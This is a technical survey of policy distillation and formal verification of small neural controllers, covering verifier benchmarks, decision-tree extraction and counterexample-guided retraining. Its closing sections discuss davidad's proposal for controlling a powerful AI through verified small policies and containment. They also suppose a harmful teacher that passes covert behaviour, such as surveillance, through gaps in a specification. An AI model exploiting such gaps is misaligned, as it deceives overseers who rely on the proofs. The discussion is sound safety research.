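Small students did best when they chose their own actions during training and also learned from the rewards. On Atari and Procgen, the small networks also had a simpler design than their teachers, so size may not explain all of their lower scores.

The small MuJoCo students had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and lost almost no performance. But even linear policies can learn such tasks from rewards, so this result doesn't show that distillation was necessary. Spigler compared distillation with PPO alone, which did much worse, but made this comparison only for students larger than their teachers.

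Rewards also help when the teacher is poor. Spigler added noise to the weights of some Atari teachers until their scores fell to 34% of the original. Large students that learned to copy these teachers from the students' own runs reached 46%, and those that also learned from rewards reached 64%.

### Distillation in language models

A language model is also a policy, since it observes the text so far and chooses the next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced a large model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that the model's developers also trained smaller models to imitate it. Several of these, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned from about 800,000 samples prepared with the large model. The developers report that the models trained by imitation did better than small models they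 had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

This result is hard to apply to control policies because the small language models had already learned from large amounts of text, while the students in the control experiments started with random weights. A pretrained model might start in a region where gradient descent works well, so its success is weak evidence of how a narrow network trains from scratch. Even the smallest language model also had more than ten thousand times as many parameters as the medium Atari student.

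Distilled models also benefit from the computation used to train their teacher, which directly trained models lack. If a small model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts will all fail 98.4% of the time, leaving it no successful example to learn from. The teacher's solutions provide such examples. Distillation's advantage could therefore come entirely from better data, even if the small network gets stuck just as easily with distillation as with direct training.

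The students also learned from texts the teacher had produced, so the earlier concern about compounding errors applies. If an answer has 10,000 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 100,000, ten times the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. If the student instead trains on states it reaches itself, the bound with $u=1$ is 10. On-policy distillation for language models follows the same reasoning, with the student writing the text and the teacher supplying its probabilities for each next token.

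### The student is still a narrow network

Distillation replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but gradient descent still has to train the small network. The experiments with planted targets were a kind of distillation with perfect answers and unlimited data. Even so, when the learner and target each had 17 neurons, only about 13% of learners found the exact solution.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates three sources of error in imitation: too few demonstrations, an imperfect search within the policy class, and a policy class that doesn't contain the expert's policy. A teacher network can label as many states as needed, so distillation largely removes the first source of error but not the other two.

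Larger networks can also fail to copy a teacher, even when they share its design. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a ResNet-20 image classifier to imitate another ResNet-20. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Yet after 300 passes through the data, the two agreed on only 79% of the training images. Agreement rose to 83% after 5,000 passes, and switching to the Adam optimizer made it worse.

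To test whether the starting point was responsible, Stanton and colleagues started the student at a weighted average of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the average, training ended at a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to almost 100%. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights didn't help.

The plots of the loss suggest that the failed students ended in a separate basin, but they show only a two-dimensional slice, so there could be a way out in another direction. Agreement with the teacher was also still rising slowly when training stopped. Copying is not always this hard. LeNet-5, a small network, learned to agree with an identical teacher on more than 99% of handwritten digits it hadn't seen.

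Control policies can have similar trouble. In Miner, one of the Procgen games, Spigler's teachers scored 4.57 on new levels. Students of the same size and design scored 1.87 when they learned to copy the teacher on its runs, and 2.51 when they learned to copy it on their own runs. These students were large enough to represent the teacher's policy, so size can't explain the gap. Too little training might explain it, since the students trained for 2 million steps and the teachers for 30 million. Larger students did better with the same number of steps as the smaller ones, scoring 3.34 when they trained on their own runs.

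Avé and colleagues provide a clearer case. They wanted to distill a Breakout policy into a student network with 8-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones. A student distilled with 8-bit weights from the start never learned a sensible policy, but one first trained with 32-bit weights, then rounded to 8 bits and trained further, performed about as well as its teacher. Since an 8-bit network can represent a good policy, the direct attempt must have failed largely because of training.

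A poor copy is therefore weak evidence that the student is too small. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that small image classifiers matched very large teachers less closely than they matched medium-sized teachers, and were less accurate as a result. The paper attributes this to the students' limited capacity. But disagreement alone cannot establish that capacity is the cause, because Stanton and colleagues' students disagreed with teachers of their own size.

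### What to do when the copy is poor

The easiest remedy is to train the student again from new random weights, which was practical for the small networks in the planted experiments. Retraining is easier in distillation than in reinforcement learning because, as Green and colleagues point out, many students can learn from the same recordings. But it helps only if the results vary between runs. Stanton and colleagues' students agreed with their teacher on 77.2% of test images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points over ten runs, so even the best of 30 runs would probably have reached only about 78%.

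A slightly wider student is another option. Two extra neurons were almost always enough for the 17-neuron targets, and Spigler's larger students generally scored higher. However, Stanton and colleagues found that the student's size made very little difference to how well it matched a group of teachers. Extra width seems to help with only some failures to copy, so it makes sense to add it in small steps and stop when the return is good enough.

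Pruning the teacher avoids starting from random weights. The smaller network keeps many of the teacher's weights, so it may start close enough to a good solution for further training to succeed. The experiment with mixed starting weights makes this plausible, though it didn't involve pruning. Making the network narrower requires removing whole neurons, which changes its function more abruptly than removing single connections.

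The student can also learn from what happens inside the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) points to earlier methods that use the teacher's internal features as hints. The planted experiments suggest why this could help. There, neurons got stuck because other neurons compensated for their errors. If each learner neuron had to match one particular target neuron, its loss would be

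$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac12\left(\max\{0,w^\top x\}-\max\{0,v^\top x\}\right)^2\right],$$

and no other neuron could compensate. This is the problem with one learner neuron and one target neuron, which gradient methods provably solve under mild assumptions. A student smaller than its teacher has no partner for every neuron, so someone must choose which features it should match.

Avé and colleagues used a simpler signal of this kind. Their student also learned to predict the teacher's estimate of the return, which improved the student's internal features and score. They could remove this extra output after training, so the final policy was no larger. For cases where the teacher is much larger than the student, earlier work proposed another remedy, a medium-sized "teacher assistant" network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student.

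An approximate copy is often enough, though. Even the trapped learners with 17 neurons reproduced about 99% of the variation in their target's output, and Rusu and colleagues' medium student matched its teacher's average score with 7% of the parameters. If the aim is to verify the student, it doesn't need to match the teacher exactly, because the proof will be about the student itself.

The average disagreement is still a poor measure of whether a copy is good enough. A robot might need to make an emergency stop in one state out of a thousand. If the student gets only those states wrong, it agrees with the teacher 99.9% of the time but never brakes when it should. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* also cites evidence that students can match their teachers more closely without getting better at the task. A distilled policy therefore needs tests of its return and of its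 behaviour in rare, dangerous states. If it fails in those states, adding more of them to the training data addresses the problem directly.

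## Verifying a small policy

Tests can easily miss a rare failure. If a policy fails from one starting state in 10,000, fifty random test runs have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing it. A formal proof covers every input, so it rules out such failures, but the computation it needs can rise very steeply with the number of neurons.

### Why size makes proofs expensive

Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Let

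$$f(x)=\max\{0,x\}-\max\{0,x-1\},\qquad 0\le x\le 2,$$

and suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative. Up to $x=1$ the second neuron is off, so $f(x)=x$. Above that both neurons are on, and $f(x)=x-(x-1)=1$. The true range is therefore $[0,1]$.

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to work out the range of each neuron separately. Here the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between $0-1$ and $2-0$. These interval bounds, $[-1,2]$, are too loose to prove the property because they combine the first neuron's value at $x=0$ with the second neuron's value at $x=2$.

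Splitting the inputs at $x=1$ fixes this. On $[0,1]$ the second neuron is always off, and the output bounds are $[0,1]$. On $[1,2]$ the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output bounds are $[0,2]$. Both lower bounds are zero, which completes the proof.

Only the second neuron needed this treatment, because it is off for some inputs in the range and on for others. A network with $N$ such neurons may have $2^N$ on/off combinations to check. Twenty neurons give about a million combinations, and 300 give about $2\times10^{90}$.

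Many combinations of active and inactive neurons can never occur. A network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ neurons divides the input space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom Ni$ regions. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 20 billion regions, which is still a lot to check one by one. Deeper networks can have far more.

No verification method is likely to be fast on every network, because neural network verification is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). A benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty by turning logical formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula, so a verifier that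 was fast on every network could also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

### How current verifiers avoid most of the cases

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Instead of a fixed range for each neuron, a verifier can keep track of how the neuron depends on the input. In the example, the first neuron equals $x$ throughout. The second never rises above the straight line $x/2$, and it never falls below $\alpha(x-1)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

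$$x-\tfrac x2\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; x-\alpha(x-1).$$

The lower bound, $x/2$, is never negative, so it proves the property without a split. The upper bound depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ it is $x$, which reaches 2, and with $\alpha=1$ it is exactly 1.

The tool that won the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. If the bounds still don't settle the question, it uses branch and bound, which splits an input range or an undecided neuron into two cases, computes new bounds for each, and drops any case that the bounds prove. If ten rounds of splitting are enough, the last round has at most 1,024 cases, even if the network has hundreds of undecided neurons. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on this combination and compute the bounds on graphics processors.

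The networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, show how much verifiers have improved. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. They take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, the proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

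The table shows how many cases α,β-CROWN settled on some of the benchmarks, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Object recognition with a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
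| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are by far the largest networks here, but they have only five inputs, and each varies within a small range; the camera, for example, moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. When the inputs barely change, most neurons stay on or stay off, so few are undecided. The CIFAR-100 results look worse partly because the benchmark's designers removed the cases that a basic method could prove.

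A guarantee for a controller often has to cover a much larger set of inputs. The safety certificates in the table, for example, must hold for every state within stated limits. Although the networks are tiny, PyRAT, which came third in the competition, settled only eight of the twelve cases.

Verifiers can also be wrong. On the main benchmarks, the organisers counted 55 incorrect or unsupported answers from one sampling-based tool, five from a second tool and two from a third. They also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. The next competition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

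### From one decision to a whole run

The ACAS Xu properties specify which advisories the network may give for certain inputs, but not whether the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that they will also requires a model of how the aircraft move and how the pilot responds, and the proof has to follow the network and this model together over time.

Errors in the bounds can then build up from step to step. Suppose a robot at position $x$ always moves halfway back to zero, so its movement is $u=-x/2$ and its next position is $x+u=x/2$. If it starts between −1 and 1, it will be within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But interval bounds ignore the link between $x$ and $u$. They put $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bounds are about ±58. A verifier can avoid this by tracking how $u$ depends on $x$, but with a nonlinear network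 and nonlinear physics it can only track this approximately.

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind in 2026. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than some networks that tools can verify in isolation. One problem, in which a spacecraft approaches another and must keep below a speed limit, remains unsolved. The controller behaves well in simulations, but one tool's bounds grow too wide to prove safety over the full 40 seconds. Another tool could prove safety only after the range of starting speeds was halved. The controller has two layers of 256 neurons, like the standard SAC policies described earlier, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear speed limit, not to the network.

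For verification, how a controller was trained can matter as much as its size. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Both controllers tested have two layers of 64 neurons, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of nearby states, which makes the second controller's behaviour more robust. The table shows how long each of three tools took to produce a proof.

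| Tool | Trained on single states | Trained on sets of states |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 seconds |

Making a policy smaller is therefore only one way to make it easier to verify.

### Decision trees copied from a network

A small policy can also be a decision tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama copied trained networks into decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball's speed is above 1.2, and ends at a leaf that gives the action. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so a tree with 16 leaves has 16 cases to check for a single decision, whereas a network with 16 undecided neurons may have 65,536.

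Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. On cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, an earlier method for training trees scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. Bastani and colleagues take the view that large networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. Their method, VIPER, repeats the DAgger cycle with a tree as the student. Unlike DAgger, it draws each new tree's training examples at random from the labelled states, favouring those where a mistake would greatly reduce the reward. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

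The weight of a state in this draw is the difference between the teacher's value for that state and the value of the worst action there. A state whose actions have values of 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, so it is a hundred times more likely to be drawn than a state whose actions have values of 10 and 9.9, which has a weight of 0.1. This weighting emphasizes the few states that matter most, where average agreement with the teacher can hide mistakes. It also keeps the trees small. For a perfect score on Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967.

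| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 out of 21 | how far the inputs can change before the action does, at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 out of 250 | the player never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 out of 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | 200 out of 200 | the system returns to rest from nearby states |
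| Simulated cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 (teacher: 4,189) | nothing |

The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. In this version a wall replaces the opponent, so the player loses only by missing the ball. Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps without getting past the paddle. The same argument applies each time the ball returns.

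Bastani and colleagues' first attempt at this proof failed. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. They fixed this in two ways, either by adding a question at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. The proof succeeded with either repair, and each check took less than five seconds.

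The cart-pole proofs are more limited. The proof for the moving cart covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the balancing cart, neither the original network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the score only required the pole not to fall too far. Bastani and colleagues instead had to copy a classical controller designed to be stable.

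They also compared the Atari Pong tree with a neural network trained for the same game, measuring how long it took to find how much the inputs could change before the action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For the network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four states and ran out of time after an hour at the fifth. Current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the tree's advantage over a small network may be much smaller today.

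### Splitting one policy into several small networks

*MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) replaces a large neural network policy with several very small networks. It first trains the large policy with an extra narrow layer just before the output, then trains a separate small network to predict the value of each neuron in that layer. The mapping from the narrow layer to the actions is linear, so it copies those weights unchanged. For the simulated cheetah, four networks of eight neurons each replace a policy of 128 neurons, which reduces the number of parameters from 5,702 to about 490.

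Across 16 tasks, the new policies had on average a ninth as many parameters as the originals, and no single network had more than 16 neurons. The table compares their scores with those of the original policy and of one small network trained by DAgger to copy the whole policy.

| Task | Original policy | Several small networks | One small network | Parameters of the several networks, relative to the original |
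|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 97 | 3% |
| LunarLander | 280 | 260 | 247 | 6% |
| BipedalWalker | 294 | 281 | −14 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,807 | 4,570 | −92 | 9% |
| Humanoid | 803 | 862 | 290 | 44% |

The single network was usually smaller than the group, so its lower scores don't show that splitting a policy is better than using one network of the same total size. On CartPole, the single network's score of 97 probably reflects how it was trained rather than its size. VIPER's decision tree kept a similar pole upright with a single test, and four neurons can compute such a rule.

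To check the policy, Dey and colleagues divide the possible inputs into boxes and compute the range of each small network's output on each box. They then combine the ranges to find which actions the policy could take. For MountainCar, which has two inputs, they used 252 boxes and could split any box where more than one action remained possible.

However, bounding each network separately ignores how their outputs are related, just as in the example of $f$. If one network computed $\max\{0,x\}$ and another $\max\{0,x-1\}$, subtracting the second's range from the first's over $[0,2]$ would again give $[-1,2]$. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten intervals per input give 100 boxes for MountainCar's two inputs and $10^{17}$ for the cheetah's 17. Splitting a policy this way therefore makes each network easy to verify, but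 the whole policy can still be hard to verify.

### Training a policy that is already easy to verify

Copying can introduce errors that the teacher didn't make. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, avoid this by training a policy that converts exactly into a simple form. They divide the states into boxes and use one linear rule in each box. With two state variables, the rule is

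$$a=b+c_1x_1+c_2x_2 .$$

A neural network chooses the coefficients $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Its only input is the set of boundaries of the current box, so every state in the box gets the same rule. Standard reinforcement learning methods can train this network. After training, one reads off the rule for each box and no longer needs the network.

In a small example from the paper, the two variables range from −2 to 2 and there are four boxes, so the final policy is 12 numbers. In the box where both variables are positive, the rule is roughly $a=-0.30-1.90x_1-1.94x_2$, which gives an action of about −3.4 at the state $(0.8,0.8)$.

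The network that produces the coefficients can be as large as training requires, because the verifier never has to analyze it. The method also avoids a copying step, which could introduce errors. The paper reports that in the best cases, which are not typical, its policies performed about as well as ordinary networks, verification was up to 438 times faster, and the method worked on a task with 12 state variables.

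The verifier still has to approximate the physics, and the number of boxes is again a limit. Splitting each of 12 variables into two intervals gives 4,096 boxes, while splitting each into ten gives a trillion. Larger boxes keep the number down but force the policy to use the same rule in situations that may need different ones.

### Using counterexamples to improve the policy

When verification fails, the counterexample shows where the policy needs to change. This suggests a cycle of copying and checking:

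1. Train a large teacher and copy it into a small student.
2. Run a verifier on the student. If it proves the property, stop.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the teacher from the same state.
4. If the teacher succeeds, add this state and others near it to the training data, labelled with the teacher's actions. Retrain the student and return to step 2.

In simplified Pong, the verifier found a mistake in the tree that the original network did not make, so the network's actions near the edge of the screen could have served as training data. Bastani and colleagues instead repaired the tree by hand and left automatic repair to later work.

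If the teacher also fails, copying it more closely won't help. The teacher may need more training, or the property may be impossible to satisfy, for example because the ball starts too far from the paddle for any player to reach it. If the property is impossible to satisfy, the only fix is to change it or the system, as with the longer paddle.

The cycle of verifying and retraining may never end in a proof. Retraining can fix one mistake and introduce another, so every property needs checking again after each round. A verifier can also stop without finding a proof or a counterexample. It then provides no new training data, and the remedies are tighter bounds, a smaller student, or training that makes the policy more robust.

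### A plan submitted as a small network

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has proposed using small policies to control what a much more powerful AI system can do. In an early draft, the powerful system submits its plan as "a much smaller policy network", with a proof that this network is safe, instead of carrying out the plan itself. People can check the proof before they let the small network act.

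The proposal uses the fact that checking a proof is often much easier than finding it. To prove that $f$ is never negative, a powerful system could try thousands of ways to divide the inputs and submit only the instruction to split at $x=1$. Checking this takes two short calculations. The checker can be a simple program, and nobody has to trust the system that found the proof.

A proof that has to list billions of cases would still be too long to check. Verification tools also don't yet routinely supply proofs that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

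Dalrymple now regards the draft as largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, a research programme he set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public funder. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to use AI to help build mathematical models of the world, state safety requirements in terms of those models, and prove that an AI system's actions would meet them. Its plans may have changed since.

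### What a proof about a small policy leaves open

A safety proof for the student doesn't show that the teacher is safe. Tian and colleagues object that nobody proves an extracted tree equivalent to the network it came from, so results about the tree apply to the network only approximately. The Pong tree made a mistake that its teacher did not, and a teacher could equally have faults that its student lacks.

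This matters little if only the student ever acts, because the proof then covers the policy in use, and a faulty teacher can't make the student violate the proven property. But the teacher may still influence any behavior the property doesn't cover. If the specification for a delivery robot rules out collisions but doesn't mention privacy, a harmful teacher could produce a robot that never collides with anyone but records everything it sees. In Dalrymple's proposal, the powerful system also needs secure containment while it works on the plan, and a proof about the small network doesn't provide that.

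A more serious limitation is that a proof holds only for the model of the environment that it uses. Two of the problems in the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues show how much can depend on the details:

- In one, a controller has half a second to bring a leaning pendulum to within about 57 degrees of upright, and must then keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does when the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool assumed that the output changes continuously, and found that the same controller fails.
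- In another, networks issue climb and descent advisories to a pilot. If the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second and the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, it stays clear of the other aircraft. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it doesn't.

Including uncertainty in the model can make a proof more reliable. For example, the proof can cover every permitted response from the pilot instead of assuming one. But covering more possibilities loosens the bounds, so the proof becomes harder and may fail even for a safe policy. A robot can also monitor whether its surroundings still match the model and stop if they don't, provided that stopping is safe.

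Uncertainty in the specification is harder to deal with. It is easy to specify that a pole must stay within a certain angle, because the angle is a variable in the model. "Do not harm anyone" does not translate directly into the model's variables, so a proof can cover only the harms that someone has defined in terms of them.

Finally, a network small enough to verify may be too small for the behaviour people want. VIPER needed three nodes to balance a pole but 9,757 to control the simulated cheetah, and that larger tree still scored slightly below its teacher. The smallest of the distilled language models mentioned earlier has 1.5 billion parameters, while the controllers in the 2026 report have at most a thousand neurons.

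Dalrymple's proposal partly answers this, because a policy for one task can be much smaller than the system that designed it. Searching for a good way to walk may take a large network and millions of trials, but some standard walking tasks need only a linear policy with about a hundred weights. Most such examples come from tasks where the policy receives a few accurate measurements, such as joint angles. A robot that has to recognise pedestrians from camera images needs a large network to turn the images into measurements, and verifying only the small policy would miss that network's errors. Bastani and colleagues gave their decision tree for Atari Pong the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model in terms of such quantities anyway.
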